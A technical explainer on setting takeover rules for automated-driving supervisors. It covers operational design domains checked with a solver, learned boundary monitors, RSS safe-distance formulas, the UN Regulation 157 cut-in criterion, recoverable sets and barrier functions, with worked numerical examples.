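Engineers often write ODDs in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values that non-programmers can read. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates these files into logic and passes them to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true together. Z3 returns "SAT" (satisfiable) if such values exist and "UNSAT" if none do.

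Their worked example is a parking assistant:

1. The user writes the ODD in YAML. One module lists supported conditions: a parking area longer than 12 metres, on a curve. Another lists unsupported ones: a puddle or snow, located on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. A top-level module requires the first and excludes the second.
2. The tool parses the file and turns each module into a logical function. It can also print the logic in a simpler notation for people to review.
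3. The user describes the current situation: 13 metres long, on a curve, with snow on the shoulder.
4. The tool turns each of these values into an assertion, a formula that the solver must treat as true.
5. The user chooses which modules to check and whether to include the current situation, and the tool combines everything into one script.
6. Z3 runs the script. Here it returns UNSAT, because the snow on the shoulder makes the unsupported module true. If the user checks only the supported module, it returns SAT.

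Leaving out the current situation at step 5 tests whether the ODD is consistent, meaning that at least one situation satisfies it. Including the current situation tests whether the vehicle is inside the ODD.

Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests that compare the tool's translations with expected outputs. They also checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against ODDs of 6 and 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results support the translation, but the ODD can still be wrong. In the parking example, the exclusion names only two locations, so snow entered under a third location, the whole lane, would pass the check.

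**A contradiction.** Suppose that a second engineer, worried about lorries running into a slow car, adds a line to the motorway ODD. Three of its constraints are now:

- road = motorway
- speed ≤ 90
- if road = motorway, then speed ≥ 100

These three conditions cannot all hold at once, so the solver returns UNSAT and the ODD is empty. A supervisor using this ODD would take over as soon as the car was switched on. A reviewer might miss the problem because any two of the conditions can hold together.

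A partial contradiction is harder to find. If the new line applies only when visibility exceeds 300 metres, the ODD excludes every clear day but still passes the consistency check. The solver returns SAT because the car can still drive legally in haze. To catch such errors, a developer can also list ordinary situations that the ODD should include and check each one.

The car can read its speed and position, and a camera can classify the surface, but suppose that nothing on board measures grip before the brakes are applied. The description of the current situation then has no value for grip, and in a satisfiability check the solver can assign any value to a missing attribute. It can assign a grip of 0.9 and return SAT while the car is driving over black ice that the camera has classified as dry.

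Deleting grip from the operational design domain (ODD) does not help. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification allows every value of any attribute it does not mention, so the ODD would then allow any level of grip.

A safer check tests whether the readings are compatible with the car being *outside* the ODD. If the solver returns UNSAT, the car is inside the ODD, whatever the missing value is. But for the motorway ODD, the solver can always choose a grip of 0.2, which would put the car outside, so the car could never confirm that it is inside. The developer has to add an assumption that links grip to something measurable, such as "if the surface is dry and the air is above 5 °C, grip is at least 0.65". The check can then succeed, but someone must show from road measurements that the assumption holds, and a diesel spill would make it false.

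The reversed question can also check whether the ODD guarantees the grip that the proof of the takeover rule assumes. A developer can ask the solver for a situation inside the ODD in which grip is below 0.61. If the ODD includes the grip constraint, no such situation exists. Without the constraint, the solver returns a situation that the proof does not cover, such as a dry road with a grip of 0.3.

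A solver is most useful during development. On the road, when every attribute has a value, the supervisor needs to make only five comparisons, which a simple computer can complete within a known time.

### Narrowing the domain when a component degrades

An ODD describes the conditions a fully working vehicle can handle. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed changing the ODD during the trip to match what the vehicle can still do, and built a proof of concept for the University of Waterloo's research vehicle.

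In Nolte and colleagues' description of this design, health monitors report the condition of each component, and a manager uses the reports to restrict the ODD, producing a *restricted operational domain*. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside that domain, and a supervisor selects the response, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose dirt reduces the range of the forward sensors to 50 metres. A car with a 0.5-second delay that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 78 km/h or less. The manager therefore replaces "speed ≤ 90" with "speed ≤ 78". A car travelling at 85 km/h is now outside its domain, although nothing on the road has changed, and it can return by slowing to 78 km/h.

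This is less drastic than the repaired rule, under which any violated internal constraint causes an immediate takeover. A partial fault can instead restrict the domain by tightening an external constraint, so that immediate takeover is reserved for faults that no restriction can make safe. But the driving function must receive the new limit to stay within it, and according to Nolte and colleagues, that connection was left to future work.

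The proof for the healthy vehicle assumes full sensor range, so it doesn't automatically cover the restricted domain, even though a smaller set of conditions is usually easier to handle. Each degraded state needs its own argument, and five components that can each be healthy or degraded already give 32 states.

### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts can write "speed ≤ 90" from experience, but they may not know which combinations of rain, darkness and speed a learned system can handle. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead construct the boundary of the operational design domain from data recorded during operation.

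Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point surrounded by a bell-shaped function, whose value falls from 1 at the anchor towards 0 far away. For a new condition x, the method combines the values αᵢ(x) from all the anchors into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Two anchors that each contribute 0.6 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using recordings not used in the construction, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions.

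Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 anchors. They allowed the threshold to exclude up to 10% of valid conditions. More than 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were in the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% and 46% of the conditions in that ODD. The 10% limit applies to new conditions that resemble the recordings, whereas the test also covered parts of the ODD that were missing from the recordings. For a takeover rule, this would mean few missed exits but many unneeded takeovers in valid but rare conditions.

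A simpler approach is to draw a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. In a test with one region left out, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of points from that region. The anchor method accepted 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% after the developers supplied points from the region as examples to exclude.

Its main weakness is that it learns where data are dense, which may not be where driving is safe. If a fleet regularly drives too fast in fog and has so far avoided crashes by luck, the ODD will include those speeds in fog.

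### Drawing the boundary from measured performance

A developer can instead record where the learned component fails. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, ran an object detector on 6,127 driving images labelled with weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality. Their method sorted the conditions into ten groups and linked each group to reliable or unreliable detection with a fuzzy rule, which lets a condition belong partly to a group.

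Two groups were unreliable, one on clear city streets at night and the other on overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues wrote the result as an ODD in the style of ISO 34503, with a list of included conditions and two conditional exclusions. The ODD covered 87% of 2,626 further images.

The output is readable, but a computer could not use the exclusions as written because each gives a single set of values, such as a brightness of 18.167, instead of a range. Almost no real image would match those values exactly, so someone would have to decide how far around them the exclusion extends.

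The group also tested the fuzzy rules as a monitor inside this ODD. The detector hazardously missed a stopped car ahead in about 0.5% of images. The monitor caught none of these misses and raised false alarms in 3.2% of images. A neural network trained for the same task caught most of them but raised false alarms in 77% of images. Salvi and colleagues argue that their monitor did not help because the ODD already excludes unreliable conditions. That explanation is only partly convincing, because in about 40% of the images inside the ODD, the detector missed an object, usually a harmless one, and the monitor raised no alarm.

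The limit can also depend on the manoeuvre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They applied eight kinds of disturbance, including noise, fog and changes in brightness, to 1,996 driving clips. For each type of scenario, they looked for the strongest noise at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its normal value.

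The limit across all clips was a noise level of 50. It was 50 for lane keeping and vehicle following, but at least 70, the highest level tested, for stop signals and intersections. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that a traffic light remains visible through noise that hides the edge of a lane. The limit was 30 for edging to the right around an obstacle, although this figure comes from only seven clips.

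Some of the scenarios that tolerated the most noise also had the worst failures. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, the path deviation fell into the two most severe bands in 11.8% of cases at stop signals and 2.9% of cases in lane keeping. A wrong decision at a stop signal changes the whole path, while a lane-keeping error is usually a small drift. An ODD based only on the noise limit would therefore be least restrictive in those scenarios.

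The severity figures are based on roughly 71 of 602 cases at stop signals and 13 of 450 in lane keeping. The noise limits are less certain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the clips, the limit for lane keeping ranged from 10 to 70. A developer could reasonably use the severity figures to decide where the supervisor should be stricter, but should not relax a limit based on this evidence.

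In logic, such limits become conditional constraints, such as "if the manoeuvre is lane keeping, noise ≤ 50". The supervisor then needs the current manoeuvre as an input, which the study took from labels on the clips. A supervisor that got this input from the driving function would be less independent, because a function that failed to detect an intersection would report lane keeping.

### Learning to predict an exit

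The boundaries described so far classify the present moment. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, instead train a monitor to predict whether the system will soon violate a safety requirement. They run many simulations, keep only the information a real vehicle could observe, and label each stretch of observations by what happened a set time later. That interval, the *prediction horizon*, depends on how long the contingency plan takes.

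*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates the underlying definition from later work by Torfah's group. An observed history is inside the ODD if, for every run of the system that could have produced those observations, the requirement still holds after any continuation of d steps. This definition treats unmeasured attributes cautiously, because if the same observations fit both good grip and ice, the history counts as inside only if the vehicle would be safe on both.

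Torfah and colleagues applied their method to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera and a neural network to steer an aircraft along a runway. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. They used 500 simulations to learn a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, that made predictions five time steps ahead.

The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the network's output. But the aircraft also left the runway near one set of markings, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor could not learn to detect this problem until the researchers added skid marks to its inputs. A learned boundary, like a handwritten one, can therefore be wrong because its list of attributes is incomplete.

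They also weighted the training towards false alarms so that the monitor would miss fewer dangerous situations. In Cluitmans's simulations of a car approaching a parked one, decision trees worked well in simple scenarios but raised far too many alarms in complex ones. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) describe earlier learned monitors as hard to interpret and too sensitive to their training data. They instead learn short formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time.

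### How much warning the rule needs

Suppose the fallback needs 30 seconds to bring the car from 90 km/h to a stop on the hard shoulder. The map gives the distance to the end of the motorway, and the supervisor must take over at least 750 metres before that point.

Fog has no mapped edge. If x is the present visibility, r the rate at which it is falling and W the warning time, the supervisor should take over when:

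x − r × W ≤ 150 metres

If visibility is falling by 2 metres per second and the warning time is 30 seconds, the supervisor takes control when visibility reaches 210 metres. If visibility is falling by only 0.1 metres per second, the supervisor takes control at 153 metres. A fixed threshold of 210 metres would cover both cases, but it would also keep the car off the road on a day with a steady 200 metres of visibility, which is inside the ODD.

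Christensen and colleagues' score also falls gradually as conditions move away from the data, and they suggest using it to define warning zones. A developer would still have to convert the score into seconds, because the same drop in score might take an hour in evening drizzle but only a moment at a tunnel entrance.

This calculation fails for a fog bank. A car at 90 km/h can pass from clear air into 50 metres of visibility within a few seconds, which is far less time than the fallback needs to reach the shoulder. Even stopping in lane takes 65 metres, including the 0.5-second delay. If a stationary car appears at 50 metres, the impact speed is about 48 km/h.

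No threshold on the visibility around the car can prevent this. On stretches where fog banks form, the developer could limit the speed to 78 km/h, from which the car can stop within 50 metres. Alternatively, the ODD could include the rate of change of visibility as an attribute and limit the fall to, for example, 2 metres per second. A solver can check that constraint like any other, but the car would need a roadside weather station or a report from a vehicle ahead to know before it reached the fog that the constraint was about to fail.

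## Setting the takeover point by a safe distance

A supervisor cannot prevent a crash if the cars are already too close when the one in front brakes, so the takeover rule also has to enforce a minimum gap beforehand. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Mobileye published in 2017, gives a formula for the smallest safe gap, which a developer can use as a ready-made takeover rule.

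*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) defines each RSS rule as a condition paired with a *proper response*. A computer can check the condition from present values alone, such as two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. The proper response is a way of driving, usually a simple one such as braking to a stop. Whenever the condition holds, starting the proper response at that moment must avoid a collision. The supervisor therefore doesn't need to estimate future risk, for which Törngren and colleagues gave no formula.

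### Deriving the same-lane distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start with one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the lead car brakes as hard as it reasonably can. The following car accelerates until its response begins, and then brakes only moderately. Five quantities besides the lead car's speed settle the outcome:

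- v, the following car's speed;
- ρ, its response time;
- a, the most it could accelerate during that time;
- b, the braking rate it is certain to reach afterwards;
- B, the hardest braking to expect from the lead car.

With both cars at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the distance builds up as follows:

1. During the response time, the following car covers vρ = 12.5 metres at its present speed.
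2. Accelerating adds ½aρ² = 0.25 metres and raises its speed to 26 metres per second.
3. Braking from that higher speed takes (v + aρ)² / 2b = 26² / 8 = 84.5 metres.
4. The lead car, at speed u, also moves forward while it stops. It covers u² / 2B = 25² / 16 = 39.1 metres, which the following car can use.

The safe distance is the sum of the first three terms minus the fourth, or zero if that result is negative:

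d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here the formula gives a safe distance of 58 metres. It gives 45 metres, the original gap, for the earlier motorway case, where both cars travel at 30 metres per second and brake at 6 metres per second squared, with no acceleration and a response time of 1.5 seconds.

The formula compares only the positions at which the two cars stop. This is enough if b is smaller than B, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo calls this assumption crucial, and a developer who fits a car with strong brakes could easily violate it. Suppose b is 8, B is 4, the response time is 1 second and neither car accelerates. At 25 metres per second, the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the gap shrinks by 2 metres during the response time and by 2 more in the next second, as the following car brakes to the lead car's speed, so two cars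 that start 3 metres apart would pass the check and collide.

If the following car has a learned driving function, a failed network might accelerate it towards a braking car, which a careful driver would not do. The value of 2 for the acceleration term is therefore sound only if something outside the network limits the car's acceleration to that rate. With a limit of 3.5, the safe distance rises from 58 to 63 metres.

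### What the numbers do to traffic

The following distances are for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a = 2. The last column gives the traffic one lane can carry if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Response time (s) | Own braking (m/s²) | Lead car's braking (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Time gap (s) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 58 | 2.3 | 1,420 |
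| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 30 | 1.2 | 2,570 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 78 | 3.1 | 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 71 | 2.8 | 1,180 |

A common German rule of thumb is to keep a distance of half the speedometer reading in metres, which is 45 metres at 90 km/h. A driving function that learned this habit from human drivers would keep 15 metres more than the second row requires. Under every other row it would be too close even in steady traffic, so the supervisor would take over as soon as the car caught up with another. The fallback would then brake to open a gap, and if another driver pulled into it, the supervisor would have to brake again.

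The second row looks best, but it requires the fallback to brake at 6 metres per second squared at every takeover, which is harder for the drivers behind to react to. Braking that hard also needs the grip of a dry road, so the operational design domain must exclude roads with less grip.

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open software library that implements RSS, suggests a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3.5 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the lead car. It takes the two braking values from German driving schools and notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². When both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, these values give a safe distance of 89 metres, almost twice the customary German gap. Intel describes them as a conservative starting point, open for discussion.

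### Using the rule as a switch

Hasuo maps RSS directly onto the Simplex architecture. The monitor checks the condition and switches to the fallback when the condition is about to fail, and the fallback carries out the proper response. The response time ρ must cover the time from that moment until the fallback's brakes take effect. In the repaired rule, this was the switching time s plus the brake delay d, 0.5 seconds in total.

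Suppose the cars are 70 metres apart, both travelling at 25 metres per second, and the supervisor uses the first row of the table. The gap is then 11.8 metres more than the safe distance. If the lead car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks, and the safe distance grows because a slower lead car needs less room to stop. Together these changes reduce the margin by 25 metres per second, the following car's speed, so the condition fails after 0.47 seconds. The fallback's brakes come on at 0.97 seconds, and the following car stops 6.6 metres behind the lead car. The safe distance includes those 6.6 metres in case the driving function accelerates, which it did not do here.

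The takeover was unnecessary if the driving function was working correctly and about to brake at 0.8 seconds, because a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared would have stopped the vehicle 37 metres short. With the values in the second row, the margin would have lasted 1.6 seconds and the supervisor would not have taken over. The supervisor acts early in the first case because its fallback brakes gently and needs more distance to stop.

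Hasuo's monitor hands control back once the condition holds again. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) require the condition to hold "robustly" first, a form of hysteresis. They prove that a system that switches control this way is safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the same-lane rule itself.

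With many vehicles nearby, the supervisor applies the rule to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its own car's acceleration. This works because the responses never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small addition, such as requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, would remove this guarantee, because the car might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

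### Why each scenario needs its own condition

The same-lane formula assumes that both cars move in the same direction along one path. If a car is coming the other way, its stopping distance increases the required gap rather than reducing it, and both cars have to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define a separate condition and response for each type of encounter.

Two cars side by side on a motorway are usually safe, even though there is no gap between them along the road. Under RSS, a situation is therefore dangerous only when the distance along the road and the sideways distance are both too short. The response depends on which distance became too short last. If a car ahead slows, the car behind must brake. If a car in the next lane drifts across, both cars must stop moving sideways towards each other.

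The sideways distance leaves very little room for error. Intel assumes a lane 3 metres wide and a car 2 metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side. If another driver drifts with a sideways acceleration of 0.2 metres per second squared, takes 2 seconds to respond, and then corrects at 0.8, the car moves exactly half a metre. With a larger assumed drift, ordinary overtaking would count as dangerous, and the supervisor would take over whenever a car came alongside.

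If the neighbour keeps drifting, RSS requires the other car to brake or steer away, as long as this does not cause another crash. The car plans this manoeuvre by assuming that the neighbour will keep moving as it is now, so RSS no longer uses its worst-case assumption once another driver has broken the rules.

**Crossings.** Neither car is behind the other at a junction, so the condition depends on who has priority. A car that must give way is safe as long as it can still stop before the other car's path. At 50 km/h, with the first row's values, stopping takes 35 metres. If the driving function showed no sign of slowing, a supervisor would have to take over at that distance, so it needs data on right of way as well as the cars' positions. Even a car with a green light must brake for a car without priority that is stuck in the junction, if it has enough room to do so.

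Pedestrians can set off in any direction, so RSS draws a zone around them. For someone standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, which gives a radius of 50 centimetres. For someone running at 10 km/h, they state a distance of roughly 15 metres, but the same parameters give only about 5, so a developer should recalculate such figures before using them.

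On a road where cars have priority, RSS lets the vehicle assume that a person on the pavement will stay there. If that person steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible for the collision. This rule divides blame reasonably, but a supervisor is meant to prevent harm. If a developer adopts the rule unchanged, the supervisor will not slow the car for a child standing at the kerb.

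Hasuo accepts that no list of conditions will cover every scenario, and would leave the driving function in charge where none applies. That is better than having no supervisor, but it leaves no takeover rule for the unusual situations where a learned system is least reliable. A stricter developer could treat any scenario without a condition as outside the operational design domain.

### A cut-in criterion in law

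*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) specifies which cut-ins an automated lane-keeping system must handle without a collision. These systems drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

The criterion uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The measurement takes place when the intruding car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment exceeds:

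closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The intruding car must also hold a steady speed lower than the automated car's, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the measurement.

Suppose the automated car travels at 25 metres per second and a car travelling at 15 metres per second moves in front of it. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the limit is 10 / 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. If the gap is 15 metres, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds and the system must avoid the crash. If the gap is 10 metres, the law does not require the system to avoid the crash, but the system must still reduce the risk and may not simply switch itself off.

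The formula has the same structure as the RSS distance. Losing 10 metres per second while braking at 6 m/s² uses 8.3 metres of the gap, and a delay of 0.35 seconds uses another 3.5, for a total of 11.8 metres. But the RSS same-lane distance for these speeds, with the second row's braking values, is 55 metres. Almost all of the difference arises because RSS allows for the slower car braking to a standstill, while the regulation assumes it keeps its speed. If the slower car moved in 15 metres ahead and immediately braked at 8 m/s², the automated car could not stop in time by braking at 6 m/s², even with an instant reaction.

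A supervisor that used only the same-lane condition would therefore take over at every such cut-in closer than 55 metres, including many that a driving function could handle by easing off. The regulation's limit is no better as a trigger, because it marks the last moment when braking can help. At 11.8 metres, the brakes must come on within 0.35 seconds of the measurement. A supervisor that needs 0.5 seconds to apply them has to decide 0.15 seconds before the wheel reaches the measuring point. If the sideways movement has been visible for only the minimum 0.72 seconds, the supervisor has 0.57 seconds to recognise it as a cut-in.

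For ordinary following, the regulation sets a time gap that rises with speed, reaching 1.6 seconds (26.7 metres) at 60 km/h. At that speed, RSS gives 30 metres if the following car is assumed to brake at 4 m/s², and 17 metres at 6 m/s². Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to national traffic rules.

Regulators are now moving away from single formulas. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems. The rules are built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft prescribes no single "bright-line performance metric", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for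 self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. A related amendment, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157. A developer seeking approval under the new rules could still use the cut-in formula but would have to justify its numbers.

### Who decides what other drivers may do

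Every distance above depends on an assumption about how another road user will behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should consider in each type of scenario, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators. Hasuo singles out the work on this standard among several efforts to advocate RSS. The standard is a useful checklist for judging a takeover rule, because a missing assumption is harder to notice than a wrong number.

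Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that choosing the numbers involves a trade-off, and critics can object that the choice is arbitrary. If B were infinite, a car would have to assume that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and the safe distance would rise from 58 metres to 97. The researchers want regulators to set the values, so that everyone knows what they may assume. The cut-in formula shows that regulators can do this, although the delegates drafting it had not yet settled its terms, according to session notes published by GlobalAutoRegs.

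Another option is to estimate the values from data. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) proposes a way to fit them to recordings of ordinary driving and evaluates the result on traffic in Los Angeles. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts other vehicles' movements, infers braking and acceleration limits from their past paths, partly to avoid excessive caution. Such data can show which gaps people accept, but the takeover rule depends on the hardest a lead car might brake. Ordinary recordings contain few emergency stops, so values fitted to them could easily underestimate this.

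The objection that RSS is too cautious is stronger for a supervisor than for a planner, because a planner can keep a longer gap, whereas a supervisor interrupts the driving function's planned manoeuvre. *Vision Zero* (2019) states that RSS has aimed for agile driving from the outset, because overly defensive cars would block traffic. Whether it achieves this depends on the parameter values. Intel calculates that at 50 km/h with a 2-second response time, allowing for acceleration of 4 metres per second squared doubles the required distance from about 40 to 80 metres. It suggests assuming that cars accelerate only up to the speed limit. In the 58-metre example, a car already at the limit would then need 52 metres. Hasuo mentions an extension that lets the proper response include a swerve, which allows a much weaker condition but needs a fallback that can steer safely.

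A third objection is that RSS assumes correct perception. If the supervisor does not detect the lead car, it has no distance to check, and a proof about the formula does not help. Hasuo replies that researchers have begun to make the conditions tolerate errors in measured positions and in object recognition, for example by using a network's confidence scores.

### A guarded state before the dangerous one

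RSS distinguishes only safe and dangerous situations, so the fallback has no warning before it must act. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) adds a *guarded* state between the two. The car in the paper sends its path planning to a nearby server over a 5G network and can fall back to an onboard planner. The remote planner's response time is 0.450 seconds, compared with 0.319 for the onboard planner, so it needs a longer safe distance.

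The situation is guarded when the gap is too short for the remote planner to respond but long enough to switch to the local planner and let it respond. The remote planner stays in control while the local planner starts running at a low rate, with its settings adjusted for the proper response. The car switches to the local planner and brakes if the gap shrinks further, and just stops the preparation if the gap grows again.

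In simulation, switching took an average of 95.76 milliseconds without preparation and 53.69 with it. The researchers triggered the rules ten times in each of three scenarios. At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels about 1 metre in the 42 milliseconds saved, so preparation shortens the safe distance only slightly.

The larger benefit is avoiding switches. During eight drives on public roads in which a second car deliberately created dangerous situations, the state went from safe to guarded and back seven times. A two-state rule would have switched each time. In six other cases the state went from guarded to dangerous with the fallback prepared, and in four it went straight from safe to dangerous. Those four are unsurprising because, with the first row's acceleration and braking values, the guarded band at 25 metres per second is only about 3 metres wide, and a lead car braking at full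 strength uses that up in 0.12 seconds.

Dehler and colleagues switched between two planners of their own, so the times may differ when an independent supervisor takes over from a learned driving function. The response times are 99th percentiles, so a system running ten cycles a second exceeds them about once every ten seconds. Dehler and colleagues argue that the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, will very probably be fast enough. Percentiles are adequate for comparing designs, but the requirement on an RSS rule holds only if ρ is a true upper limit. A developer who wanted to use the guarded state in a real takeover rule would have to replace the percentiles and the average switching time with worst-case values, which would move the band outwards.

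## Setting the takeover point by what the fallback can still recover from

RSS needs a separate formula for each type of encounter, and a learned driving function can get into situations for which nobody has written one. A more general criterion uses the *recoverable set*, which contains every state from which the fallback can still keep the vehicle safe. The supervisor must take control while the vehicle is still in this set, and it must allow for the worst that the driving function could do before the fallback takes effect.

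### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking starts 0.2 seconds after the supervisor's check, and until then the driving function may accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared.

1. The car covers 3.0 metres in those 0.2 seconds.
2. Its speed rises to 15.4 metres per second.
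3. Braking to a stop takes 15.4² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 metres.

The supervisor must therefore take over before the gap falls below 22.8 metres. If the driving function could only hold its speed, 21.75 metres would be enough, so allowing for sudden acceleration adds about a metre to the required gap. The repaired rule had no such allowance because it assumed the driving function would keep to its current command.

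A supervisor that checks the gap at intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, needs more room. A car 22.9 metres away passes the check, but by the next one it may be 21.4 metres away and travelling at 15.2 metres per second. If it keeps accelerating until the brakes come on, it hits the obstacle at about 17 km/h. The calculation must start from the last check the car passed, so the relevant time is 0.3 seconds and the threshold is 24.9 metres.

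### The sets behind the rule

The state x in this example consists of the gap g and the speed v. Let F be the *failure set*, the states that count as a crash. The recoverable set is:

R = { x : if the fallback starts at x, the vehicle never enters F }

For the braking car, R contains every state in which g is at least v²/12. At 15 metres per second, that is 18.75 metres.

The *reachable set* contains every state that the vehicle could be in during the next τ seconds:

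Reach(x, τ) = { φ(t, x, u) : 0 ≤ t ≤ τ, u in U }

Here φ(t, x, u) is the state after t seconds if the vehicle starts at x and receives the commands u, and U contains all the commands that the driving function might issue. The takeover rule is then:

take over at x unless Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely within", and τ is the time from the present check until the fallback would take effect if the supervisor waited for the next check.

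A recoverable set is specific to one fallback. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also defines an *inevitable failure set*, from which no permitted command can prevent failure. Some states lie outside both sets. At 15 metres per second and 17 metres from the obstacle, the car's fallback can't prevent a collision, but a fallback that braked at 8 metres per second squared would stop the car in 14.1 metres. A stronger fallback therefore lets the supervisor take over later.

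Control engineers often calculate a *region of attraction* instead. It contains the states from which a controller eventually brings the system back to a target, such as an upright pendulum or the middle of a lane:

RoA = { x : under the fallback, x(t) approaches the target as t → ∞ }

This definition is too weak for a takeover rule, because a car could satisfy it and still swing into the next lane while returning to the middle of its own. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) also requires the vehicle to stay within its safety limits throughout the recovery.

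### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B turns the boundary of a safe region into a number. B is zero or more inside the region and negative outside it. The supervisor keeps the vehicle inside by limiting how fast B can fall from one step to the next:

B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(present state)

The constant γ (0 < γ ≤ 1) sets how much of the remaining margin the vehicle may use in one step. For the braking car, B = g − v²/12 is the distance that would be left after a stop.

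At 15 metres per second and a gap of 24 metres, B is 5.25 metres. If γ is 0.2 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, B must be at least 4.2 metres after the next step. Holding speed would reduce B to 3.75 metres. A filter would therefore replace that command with the mildest braking that meets the condition, about 1.8 metres per second squared if the brakes respond immediately.

A switching supervisor can use the same function and take over when B falls below a margin δ. To cover the 0.2-second delay, δ must be 4.05 metres at 15 metres per second and 8.05 metres at 30, so a fixed margin that is adequate in town would be too small on a motorway.

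Finding a valid barrier function for a real vehicle is difficult. According to Zheng and colleagues' contingency-planning review, an invalid function can leave the filter with no permitted command when another vehicle cuts in aggressively. Backup barrier functions avoid this by deriving the safe region from a fixed backup manoeuvre, but this region is usually smaller than the largest possible safe region.

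Jäger and colleagues point out that small fluctuations near the boundary can also turn the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the commands jerky and wears out the actuators. Some designs smooth the transition by blending the two controllers' commands. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other right, the blended command could send the car straight at it.

### Calculating the set in advance

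Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the largest set of states from which some command can prevent failure, even under worst-case disturbances. Solvers usually work on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and five give 10 billion. The review describes exact solutions as intractable from about five variables up, unless engineers can split the problem into smaller parts.

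An ellipsoid is much cheaper. Nesti and colleagues used one for their pendulum, with the largest volume that they could fit inside the region of attraction:

R = { x : xᵀPx < 1 }

P is a fixed matrix, so the supervisor only has to calculate one number and compare it with 1. The calculation took less than 0.4 microseconds.

They note that the rule should test the predicted next state, because a single wrong command could carry the pendulum out of the true region before the next check. They left this prediction out to save computing time and relied on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region. This caused no failures in their experiments. A car designer would need to show that the unused part of the region is large enough to cover one wrong command.

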